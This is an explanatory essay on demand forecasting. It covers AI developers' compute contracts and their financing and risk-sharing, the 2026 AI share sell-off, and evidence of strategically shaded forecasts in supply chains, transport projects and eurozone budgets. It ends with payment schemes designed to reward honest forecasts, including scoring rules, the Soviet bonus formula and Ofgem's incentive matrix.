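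Some of the $900.9 billion is uncertain. In the first amendment, which had a slightly smaller total, $213.8 billion either depended on conditions, such as a partner finding finance or finishing a building, or could be terminated before the deal took effect. The $213.8 billion figure comes from *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

OpenAI has made no such filing, and most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. It gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That 43 percent rise in five months shows how quickly its plans change. OpenAI can change a plan without paying anyone, but a contract may hold it to a figure it no longer believes.

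Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has committed to spend on computing capacity. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which shifts some of the forecast risk to them.

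Anthropic's scheduled compute obligations average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, so revenue has to grow by roughly 70 percent just to cover compute. At the latest growth rate, 47 percent in a quarter, that would take less than half a year. If revenue stopped growing, the gap would be about $49 billion a year before Anthropic paid its staff. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to cover that gap for about three years. Anthropic could survive a long pause in growth, but probably not a large and lasting fall in revenue.

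### Who loses under each contract

The simplest contract is a cloud agreement with a minimum spend. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Sean calls this payment a true-up, and it works as take-or-pay. If demand falls short, Anthropic's shareholders lose first, and the cloud companies lose only if Anthropic can't pay. If a cloud company fails to deliver, it bears the loss instead. For example, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

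Other contracts commit the buyer to much less than their face value. SpaceX, which rents out AI chips that it owns, disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (Willison (2026), quoting SpaceX's S-1). The agreements could bring SpaceX about $45 billion, but Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. SpaceX therefore bears most of the risk of a fall in demand, while Anthropic bears the risk that SpaceX will withdraw the capacity when Anthropic needs it most. Further deals between them have since raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

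A company that buys chips outright may have to pay part of the price in advance. Suppose a developer orders $1 billion of chips, pays $200 million up front and then cancels. If the chipmaker keeps the deposit and resells the chips for $700 million, the developer loses $200 million and the chipmaker loses $100 million. A larger deposit would move more of the loss to the developer. Suppliers can also take on more risk by helping customers pay. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, all of which supply its compute.

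#### Debt secured on chips

Borrowing lets a developer use chips that it couldn't afford to buy. Epoch AI, a research group, traced how investors committed $34.5 billion to provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of Google's chips:

1. A company set up for this one purpose borrows the money and buys the chips.
2. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
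3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips.
4. The proceeds go first to the senior lenders, who put up $30 billion. Broadcom makes up what they are still owed, to a reported maximum of $29 billion.
5. The junior lenders, who put up $4.5 billion, receive whatever is left, with no guarantee.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding. Ignoring interest, the losses would depend on what the chips sold for:

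| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $29 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The interest rates reflect this order. Most of the senior debt pays 5.75 percent, and the junior debt pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI notes that the gap overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee because it also reflects the senior lenders' right to be paid first.

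The second and third rows are most likely if AI demand falls everywhere. Other developers would then be getting rid of chips too, so the price would be low, and Broadcom would be selling fewer new chips when its guarantees came due. If only Anthropic lost customers, and they went to a rival, the rival might well want the chips.

#### Leases on buildings

The buildings for those chips have a longer chain of payers. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites that together carry about $15.2 billion of debt, the developer TeraWulf borrows through project companies to build the data centre. The cloud company Fluidstack rents it for ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return for that promise, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Lenders lose money only if all of these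 companies fail to pay, or if a loss falls outside the limits of Google's promise. TeraWulf bears the risk that the building is late or that nobody wants it after ten years.

Some leases deal with that last risk through a residual-value guarantee, a promise that the asset will still be worth a set amount on a given date. Suppose a $1 billion building has a guarantee of $600 million at the end of its lease. If the tenant leaves and the building sells for $400 million, the guarantor pays the $200 million difference. A tenant that is also the guarantor can sign a short lease and still carry much of the long-term risk.

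Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, because investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a project that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was under $9 billion. But that conclusion depends on companies being willing to guarantee such loans, and their willingness has limits. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, cut its proposed initial guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that same month, from as much as $250 billion to under $120 billion.

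### The share sell-off of late 2026

Investors began to doubt the forecasts in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, The Next Web reported, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. 吕 reported that some investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, after earlier expecting about $2 trillion. OpenAI reportedly cut the target for its next fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

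So far, shareholders have borne the losses from these doubts. A fall in share prices means investors now expect less profit or want a higher return for the risk, and it can happen while every data centre is full. A shortfall in demand would appear as idle chips, falling usage or missed payments. In Anthropic's figures to the end of September, revenue was still growing and the company was renting extra compute at short notice. Growth had slowed, however, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Figures for the months of the sell-off are not yet available and could change this assessment.

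The sell-off also did not stop investors from paying for compute. Anthropic had proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes. On 18 November it sold 980 million at $83 (Anthropic (2026)). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), and the shares opened 34 percent above the sale price the next day (Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026)).

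Suppliers with one dominant customer face more risk. All of the roughly $300 billion in contracts that AIStockWire lists for Oracle, the software and cloud company, are with OpenAI. In November, Oracle insisted that the contract was fully funded and dismissed in advance any reports to the contrary, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. Even if the money is in place today, Oracle will depend on OpenAI's revenue for years.

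A sell-off can also cause a shortage of compute even if demand doesn't change. Anthropic warned investors that some of its partners rely on outside financing to build, and that capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more if lenders pulled back.

### When a developer buys too little

In 2026 Anthropic's forecast was too low. Amodei had said in the interview that he couldn't risk buying for tenfold growth. Growing at that rate from $10 billion, revenue would have reached about $42 billion a year by mid-August, but in the third quarter it was running at $68 billion a year.

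Anthropic made up some of the difference by renting compute on short-term contracts, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. In its amended filing, it said that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change to the short-term compute and to a $2.0 billion charge, unrelated to forecasting, for matching employees' donations.

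Anthropic didn't give the size of the premium. If short-term compute cost one and a half times as much, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the quarter would have ended with a profit of about $1.1 billion. That doesn't show that the original decision was a mistake, because with a 50 percent premium and no cost of delay, waiting is cheaper for any unit of compute that has less than a two-thirds chance of being needed. Anthropic's shareholders paid the premium, which was the price of insurance against the year-late case.

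Customers didn't pay higher prices because of the shortage. New model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second, Nolan reported. A developer that can't rent more compute must turn customers away, limit how much each can use, or charge more. A usage limit spreads the loss across many customers, regardless of how much they value the service, while a price rise keeps the customers who can pay most and gives the developer the extra money. Either way, customers can go to a competitor, which Amodei named as the main danger of buying too little.

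The shortage could continue even though Anthropic has signed for so much capacity. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction, when that capacity would have power and what late delivery would cost. According to Sean, Microsoft has already told investors that some of the capacity it rents is arriving later than planned.

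The opposite error, buying too much capacity, could soon follow. Growth of 47 percent a quarter compounds to about 4.7 times a year, close to the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had bought capacity for tenfold growth.

### Dividing compute inside a company

An AI company uses compute to train new models and to run existing ones for customers (inference). Amodei says the company chooses its total compute in advance, and customers then determine the split. He gave Patel a simplified example in which a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and takes in $3 of revenue for each $1 of compute that serves customers. The middle row below is his example, and the other two apply the same numbers to a forecast that was too high and one that was too low.

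| Compute that customers use | Compute left for research | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

Compute that customers don't use goes to research, whereas a power station without customers would stand idle. This only partly offsets the cost of forecasting too much demand. Amodei said that returns diminish, so 1.4 times as much training compute may make only a slightly better model, and a better model brings in no money until customers use it. When the forecast is too low, customers take compute from research while the company reports its best profits.

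Anthropic's actual compute spending leaned towards research. In the first half of 2026, it spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which $2.4 billion went to serving customers, according to Kahn. Kahn also puts research compute at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds the total, so it probably includes other research costs such as pay.

Safety research competes with other research for the same compute, and it has no customers whose demand could increase its share. A company can reserve a fixed amount for it, as OpenAI did in July 2023, when it promised a new safety team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team the following May. The promise was also weak in form because it covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 units and later has 900, it has reserved only about 2 percent. Reserving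 a share of the company's compute each year would keep up with growth and protect safety research when the forecast is too low.

### Public computing programmes

Public programmes allocate compute by choosing among researchers' applications instead of charging a price. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers access to computing that government agencies and companies contribute. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

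Public computing programs rely on two forecasts. The government forecasts total demand when it decides how large a machine to buy, and each applicant forecasts how many hours a project will need. If the government's forecast is too low, some researchers' applications fail because there isn't enough computing time. If an applicant's forecast is too high, other researchers lose hours they could have used, because unused computing time can't be stored.

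Awards of computing time usually have an end date, so a project that starts late may lose the hours it hasn't used. A programme can also promise more hours than it has. If projects use 80 percent of their awards on average, a programme with 100 hours can award 125 and expect all 100 to be used. If every project used its whole award, 25 hours of work would have to wait, delaying the researchers at the back of the queue.

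## Why forecasters shade their forecasts

Researchers who apply for public computing time have a reason to request more hours than their projects need, because the programme may grant only part of a request. Reviewers can't easily tell a padded request from an honest overestimate.

### Chance, optimism and strategy

Suppose a city's transport office forecasts 100,000 daily passengers for a new tram line, and 60,000 turn up. The office may have been unlucky, perhaps because a large employer closed just before the line opened. Its staff may have been sincerely optimistic about the line and overlooked reasons people would keep driving. Or they may have expected 60,000 all along and published 100,000 to win a grant. That would be strategic forecasting, which means shading a forecast to influence the decision that depends on it. A single miss is consistent with all three explanations, so telling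 them apart takes other evidence.

A record of many forecasts can rule out bad luck as the cause of one-sided errors. If over-forecasts and under-forecasts were equally likely, at least nine of ten forecasts would be too high only about 1 percent of the time. But one-sided errors alone cannot distinguish optimism from strategy, because both produce them.

An investigator can distinguish deliberate shading from sincere optimism by checking whether the errors grow with what the forecaster stands to gain. A sincere optimist should be about as wrong when nothing depends on the forecast. The test is imperfect because people often choose to work on projects they believe in, so those with the most at stake may also be the most sincerely optimistic.

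The best evidence of deliberate shading is a private forecast that differs from the published one. If a tram office privately forecasts 60,000 riders but publishes a forecast of 100,000, neither luck nor optimism explains the difference. Private forecasts seldom come out except through lawsuits and leaks, and there may be an innocent reason for having two figures. The forecasters for Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel prepared a more cautious forecast for lenders than for share buyers, but lenders have more reason to ask how badly a project could do.

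### Ordering more than you need

Suppose a supplier has 100 units and two buyers need 60 each. The supplier uses proportional rationing, which fills the same fraction of every order. If both buyers order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90 instead, it gets the 60 it needs and the other gets 40.

| A orders | B orders | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
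| 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| 135 | 90 | 60 | 40 |

Once both buyers order 90, each gets the same share as before, but the supplier has orders for 180 units when they need only 120. If it expands capacity to 180 and the buyers can cancel freely, 60 units of it will sit idle.

Suppose a supplier divides 100 units between two buyers in proportion to their orders, and each buyer needs 60. Each can get its 60 by ordering one and a half times what the other orders, so neither has a reason to stop raising its order. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) shows that under proportional rationing there may be no equilibrium, meaning no set of orders that every buyer would be content to keep. A buyer can then justify any order above its need, however large.

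In practice, buyers limit how much they inflate their orders because they might receive everything they order. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) includes this risk in a version of the newsvendor problem. Several identical retailers order before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If it produces too little, it divides its output in proportion to their orders. The retailers reach an equilibrium in which each orders more than it would if supply were unlimited.

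In a simplified case, two buyers each know they need 60 units. A missing unit costs them 3 and a surplus unit costs 1. The supplier is equally likely to have only 100 units or enough to fill any order. In equilibrium, both buyers order 75. At that level, ordering one more unit would bring a buyer an extra third of a unit in a shortage, saving 1, and a surplus unit otherwise, costing 1. If the chance of a shortage rises from 50 to 75 percent, each buyer's order triples to 225, although each still needs only 60.

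Buyers pad their orders only when they fear a shortage, so orders rise and fall more than sales do. Wholesalers also pad their orders when they expect the manufacturer to run short, so the exaggeration grows with each step up the supply chain. This padding is one cause of what Lee and colleagues call the bullwhip effect. They warn that orders placed under threat of rationing may have "little or even negative informational value" to the manufacturer.

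In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere asked whether a better rationing rule would solve the problem. In their model, only the retailers know how much they need, and the supplier announces its rule in advance. Many rules reward over-ordering, but some get every retailer to order exactly what it needs. One such rule is uniform allocation, which offers everyone an equal share and divides whatever the smaller buyers leave among the rest. If 100 units are available, a buyer who needs 30 gets 30 and a buyer who needs 90 gets 70, even if the second orders 200.

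A rule that gets buyers to order honestly can't also maximise the retailers' total profit. If the second buyer had much more use for the units, giving it more than 70 would raise that total. But a rule that gave it more because its order was large would also reward other buyers for inflating their orders.

Cachon and Lariviere also found that a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that buyers can manipulate, yet its capacity will still look far too small compared with their orders. Some car makers avoid this problem by rationing cars according to past sales, but *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* points out that dealers can then influence their future shares through their current sales.

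### Cisco's vanished orders

Cisco, which makes computer networking equipment, received padded orders during the internet boom. In 2000, components were scarce and customers faced long waits, so some placed the same order with more than one supplier and planned to keep whichever delivery came first. Cisco treated these orders as real demand and committed to buying parts to fill them.

When spending on networks collapsed that winter, the duplicate orders disappeared along with many real ones. Cisco's quarterly sales fell 30 percent, from $6.75 billion to $4.73 billion, and in May 2001 it wrote off $2.25 billion of excess inventory. Shareholders bore that loss, and Cisco cut about 8,500 jobs.

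Duplicate orders account for only part of Cisco's write-off. Real demand fell so fast that Cisco would have had surplus parts even if every order had been honest, but the duplicates enlarged the surplus and made the boom look safer than it was. Electricity planners face the same problem with duplicates when one data-centre developer applies to several utilities.

### A chipmaker and its 78 suppliers

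Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) tracked forecasts order by order in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*. One of the world's largest chipmakers bought its production machines from 78 suppliers, with only one supplier for each type of machine, at an average of $1.4 million each. It sent suppliers "soft orders", forecasts with no legal force, sometimes two years or more ahead. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before delivery, which was often too late for a supplier that had not already started work.

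The chipmaker had good reason to exaggerate its forecasts. An hour's delay in installing a machine could cost it more than $100,000, while cancelling a soft order was free, and no supplier could check whether the chipmaker's needs had really changed. A supplier that trusted an inflated forecast could end up with a machine nobody wanted, but one that waited for the firm order would deliver late to an honest buyer.

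The data cover 3,031 orders between September 1999 and July 2001:

- The chipmaker turned 53.2 percent of its soft orders into firm ones and cancelled the rest.
- It changed delivery dates by an average of 3.76 months per order, counting moves in both directions.
- Each month of change to an order's date lengthened its delivery time by about a quarter of a month.
- Suppliers also delivered later after a run of cancellations. The estimated effect was nearly six times as strong when demand for equipment exceeded supply, because suppliers then had other buyers for the capacity.

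Many of the cancellations were probably honest, since the chip industry slumped in 2001 and a buyer with no wish to deceive would have cancelled machines too. The better evidence of strategy is that the chipmaker cancelled more often with suppliers that had recently delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues interpret this as retaliation, although late suppliers may differ in other ways. The coefficient of 0.19 in their statistical model means that a week's lateness raised the chance of cancellation by about 5 percentage points when the chance was close to even, not by 19 points as they say.

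In an earlier study of the same industry, *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues inferred from suppliers' behaviour how they weighed their risks. The suppliers acted as if, compared with a delay, a cancellation cost about twice as much and holding a finished machine about three times as much, so they started work late.

This caution also hurts honest buyers. If suppliers routinely halve every forecast, a buyer who needs 60 machines has to forecast 120 to get them. Everyone who knows the custom can correct for it, but a new supplier who takes the 120 literally will build too much.

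### Rail and road forecasts

Transport planners compete for public money instead of scarce machines. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compares the traffic forecast that decision-makers had when they approved each project with actual traffic in its first year. It covers 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries, which opened between 1969 and 1998 and were worth about $59 billion.

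| | Rail (25 projects) | Road (183 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average traffic compared with forecast | 51.4% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21.3% |
| Projects more than 20% above forecast | none | 28.4% |

The average rail forecast was therefore about double the actual traffic. The rail column leaves out two German lines that the researchers treated as statistical outliers. Both carried far more traffic than forecast, and including them reduces the average rail shortfall to 39.5 percent. Two lines can change the average this much because there are so few rail projects, but average traffic falls short of the forecast with or without them.

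The traffic forecast for Bangkok's $2 billion Skytrain was 2.5 times the actual traffic. The system was overbuilt, with platforms too long for its trains and rolling stock parked in the garage, and its owner ended up in financial trouble.

Road forecasts also had large errors, but in both directions, as expected from chance. Denmark was an exception. Its error grew from 3 to 55 percent between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, with traffic far above the forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that Danish forecasters had mistaken the drop in driving after the oil crises for a lasting trend. Forecasts can therefore err in the same direction for years because forecasters share an outdated assumption, even if they are neither optimistic nor strategic.

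The researchers also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects. For rail, the second most common explanation was "deliberately slanted forecasts", while for roads the main explanations were technical, such as poor data on how many trips people make. The data don't separate explanations given by project managers from those given by outside researchers, which matters because a manager's admission is much stronger evidence than a researcher's suspicion.

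#### Planners under pressure

Martin Wachs, a planning professor in California, interviewed American officials, consultants and planners. In case after case, they told him that they had revised a forecast many times because it didn't satisfy their superiors, according to Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*. The economist Charles Lave, in *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game* (1991), quotes Wachs as saying he knew of at least five people who had lost their jobs, and any chance of another in city planning, after refusing to revise a forecast or telling newspapers that someone had distorted one.

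Lave explains how a forecaster can shade a forecast without inventing anything. A ridership model needs many assumptions, such as how much a fare rise deters passengers, and each has a plausible range. Always choosing the favourable end produces what one forecaster called "compound optimism". If four assumptions each add 10 percent, the forecast rises by 46 percent, although each assumption looks reasonable.

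Not everyone who shades a forecast is after money. Lave describes planners who believe in public transport, find the first result disappointingly low and look for the assumption they think must be wrong. They wouldn't have looked if the result had been high. In such cases, even the forecaster has trouble telling optimism from strategy. Brinkman (2003), in *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*, found from 29 interviews that the forecasters most likely to bias a forecast assumed their work had little effect on policy anyway.

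Money still matters to the officials who commission the forecasts. If the federal government will pay 80 percent of a $1 billion transit line, a forecast that wins the grant brings the city $800 million. Pickrell (1992), in *A Desire Named Streetcar*, concluded that the structure of American transit grants gave local officials little incentive to seek accurate information.

### Deception, optimism or selection

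Flyvbjerg argues that deliberate misrepresentation is the main cause of forecast errors in large projects. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2009), he reasons that optimism could explain the errors if beginners had made the forecasts, but experienced professionals should have learned from past mistakes. Forecasters also don't name optimism as a main cause when asked, though he concedes that people may be unaware of their own optimism. His *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) takes a more balanced view, in which optimism explains more where political pressure is low and deliberate misrepresentation explains more where it is high.

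Forecasters may learn less from experience than one would expect, because a rail line can take a decade to open, and by then the forecaster may have moved on. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* adds that transit planners may lack the motivation or resources to look for errors in their models, and that they often reuse the same models for many projects. An uncorrected mistake would then recur in many forecasts.

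Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that demand forecasts for the projects that get built can be too high on average even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose four proposed tram lines would each carry 100 passengers, and their forecasts are 70, 90, 110 and 130. The forecasts are right on average. If the government builds the two lines with the highest forecasts, it will expect an average of 120 passengers per line and get 100. Nobody finds out that the other two forecasts were too low, because those lines aren't built.

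They tested how large this effect could be on 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the best forecast ratio of benefits to costs. The forecasts for the selected projects overstated benefits by about 15 percent when the random errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and by about 30 percent when the standard deviation was 50 percent. Stricter selection increased the overstatement. The selected projects were still much better than a random choice, so the government was right to use the forecasts, even though they led it to expect too much.

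Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. The rail figures suggest that selection isn't the whole explanation. Rail forecasts overstated traffic by 106 percent on average, or 65 percent including the two German lines, well above the 30 percent in that simulation. Governments also choose among road projects, yet roads carried slightly more traffic than forecast. Selection could still explain the difference between rail and road if rail projects face much stiffer competition or depend more on their traffic forecasts.

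Changes in American grant rules offer another test. Voulgaris (2017) found that transit forecasts became less biased as their perceived purpose moved from promoting projects, to making the competition for grants fair, to informing local decisions. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* reports that from 1990 to 2003, when money was short, forecasters had a motive to overestimate ridership to beat other applicants. The bias fell as high forecasts became less useful, which fits strategic forecasting. It also fits selection, because forecasts produce less selection bias when they count for less in choosing projects. Some of the projects had also become more modest, which made them easier to forecast. The interviews are still the best evidence for separating deception from selection, but they can show only that shading happens, not how much of the error it causes.

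### Deficit forecasts under a 3 percent limit

Eurozone governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of gross domestic product, and they submit forecasts to the European Commission. A government above the limit has to show how it will get back below it, which it can do by cutting spending, raising taxes, or forecasting that the deficit will shrink.

Suppose a government expects growth of 1.5 percent next year and a deficit of 3.6 percent of GDP. By a common rule of thumb, each extra point of growth reduces a European deficit by about half a point. If the government forecasts growth of 3 percent instead, its forecast deficit falls to 2.85 percent, and it appears to comply with the EU's 3 percent limit without cutting anything.

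The economists Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (2013) that governments' budget forecasts were too optimistic in general. Eurozone governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were already above 3 percent of GDP, forecasting rapid improvements that didn't happen. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent body supplied the forecasts.

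A government above the limit is often in a recession and may sincerely expect a quick recovery. The effect of independent bodies makes that less likely to be the full explanation, though countries that create them may already be more careful with their budgets. Either way, a rule that depends on a forecast gives the forecaster a reason to shade it. England's council grants partly avoid this problem because the national statistics office makes the population projections. Some payment schemes try to make honest forecasting profitable.

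### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also act on forecasts, which can change the outcome. If health officials forecast 1,000 cases of flu and enough people get vaccinated in response that only 400 fall ill, the forecast was both wrong and useful because people acted on it. Acting on a forecast can also help make it come true. A bank can fail because depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

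Suppose a city sets the frequency of a bus service by its forecast of ridership, and more frequent buses attract more riders, so that the number of passengers is 20 plus 0.8 times the forecast. A forecast of 100 would be exactly right. If the city forecast 150 instead, it would get 140 passengers, so the forecast would be only 7 percent too high despite being 50 percent above the accurate one. An investigator who checked only the errors would hardly notice the shading.

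A forecast of traffic jams has the opposite effect, because drivers avoid the road. If the number of cars is 180 minus 0.8 times the forecast, a forecast of 100 is again correct, but a forecast of 150 brings only 60 cars, so it is 2.5 times the actual number. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a public forecast can still be correct if people's reactions vary smoothly with it. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, which is often harder to predict than the original quantity.

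A forecaster can avoid this by stating what will happen if nobody responds. But once people respond, nobody can check that forecast against the outcome, so the forecaster has more room to shade it.

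## Payment schemes that reward honest forecasts

A tram office that doubles its ridership forecast to win a grant usually pays no penalty when half the predicted passengers don't appear. Planners have tried to change that by tying money to the forecast. The simplest way is to pay forecasters for being right, but this doesn't work on its own.

### Why paying for accuracy is not enough

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster earns the most, on average, by reporting the probability she believes. One such rule, the Brier score, deducts the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

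Suppose a town believes a proposed factory has a 30 percent chance of opening. The state pays the town $100,000, minus $100,000 times the square of the gap between the probability it reports and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the factory opens and 0 if it doesn't. If the town reports 30 percent, it receives $51,000 if the factory opens and $91,000 if it doesn't, so it expects an average of $79,000. If it reports 90 percent, it expects an average of $43,000, which is $36,000 less.

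If the state also gave $1 million for an access road to any town that put the chance at 90 percent or more, the town would give up the $36,000 to get the road. To make an honest forecast more profitable, the state would have to raise the top payment for accuracy to about $2.8 million, nearly three times the value of the road. If the threshold were 40 percent, the town would have to raise its forecast by only ten points, which would cost it $1,000 at the original top payment. The state would then need a top payment of $100 million.

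Scores also give little protection when the event is rare. Under the same rule, an engineer who believes a dam has a 1 percent chance of failing this year but reports 0.1 percent loses an average of about $8 out of $100,000. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, imposes a much larger penalty when an event happens after a forecaster called it nearly impossible. On a comparable scale, understating the risk would cost the engineer about $1,400 on average. But if the dam failed, she would owe $691,000, or $461,000 if she had been honest. If she has only $200,000, she loses all of it either way. When the dam holds, she pays about $100 if she understated the risk and about $1,005 if she was honest, so understating it now leaves her about $900 better off on average. Her record is also hard to check, because an event with a 1 percent annual chance has even odds of not happening for 69 years.

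### A bonus for promising and delivering

Soviet planners set each factory a production target and paid a bonus for meeting it, so managers had the opposite motive to the town's and understated what they could produce. A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets and based the bonus on both the target and the result. Martin Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) explains why this might lead managers to report honestly.

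Leaving out a fixed amount that doesn't affect the choice, the bonus has three parts:

- It rises by β for each unit the manager forecasts.
- It rises by α for each unit delivered above the forecast.
- It falls by γ for each unit short of the forecast.

The scheme works if α < β < γ. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.3, γ is 0.4, and the manager knows that the factory will produce 100 units.

| Forecast | For the forecast | Adjustment for the result | Bonus |
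|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 | +4 for 20 extra units | 28 |
| 100 | 30 | none | 30 |
| 120 | 36 | −8 for 20 missing units | 28 |

A unit earns more if the manager promises it (β) than if it exceeds the forecast (α), and a promised unit that the factory fails to produce costs more (γ) than the promise earned. The manager therefore has no reason to forecast too low or too high. The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above it.

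A manager who doesn't know what the factory will produce can consider one unit at a time, as in the newsvendor problem. Let F be the probability that output will fall short of the forecast.

1. If the manager adds a unit to the forecast and the factory produces it, the bonus rises by β − α, because a surprise has become a kept promise.
2. If the factory doesn't produce it, the bonus falls by γ − β.
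3. Adding the unit is worthwhile as long as (1 − F) × (β − α) is greater than F × (γ − β).
4. The two are equal when F = (β − α) / (γ − α), so the manager forecasts that quantile.

With the coefficients in the table, the quantile is 0.1/0.2, so the manager reports the median. With coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the manager reports the 75th percentile. The planner can therefore choose which quantile of the private distribution the manager reports. Weitzman recommended setting β according to the value of a unit promised in advance, α according to the value of an unexpected unit and γ according to the damage from a shortfall. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously tried to work out these values.

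The problem with the road grant also arises here. If each unit in the forecast brings the manager an outside benefit of 0.05, perhaps in extra raw materials, this has the same effect as raising β from 0.3 to 0.35, and the manager reports the 75th percentile instead of the median. If the outside benefit reaches 0.1, there is no limit to how high a forecast the manager will report. The planner can raise γ to compensate, but needs to know roughly how much the manager gains from the allocation.

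Weitzman added that managers who dislike risk will forecast less than the formula predicts, and that managers can work harder to hit their own forecast, which makes it more reliable. This is useful for a factory, but less useful when customers forecast their own demand. A company that faces a penalty for using less electricity than it forecast may leave machines running to avoid paying.

### Ofgem's matrix for energy networks

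Weitzman thought that governments could use the same idea to get honest cost estimates from contractors. Ofgem, which regulates the companies that own Britain's gas pipes and power lines, later built a similar scheme. Ofgem sets each company's spending allowance years in advance and lets companies that spend less keep part of the difference, so they gain from forecasting high costs. From 2004, Ofgem tried to counter this with its Information Quality Incentive.

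The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), a ruling on an appeal against Ofgem, sets out the version for electricity distribution companies:

1. Ofgem makes its own estimate of what the company should need.
2. It sets the allowance at 75 percent of its own estimate plus 25 percent of the company's forecast.
3. It decides what share of any underspend or overspend the company will bear. The share is 60 percent if the forecast matches Ofgem's estimate, and it falls by half a point for every 1 percent the forecast is higher.
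4. It adds an upfront reward, or deducts a penalty, that depends on how the forecast compares with its estimate.

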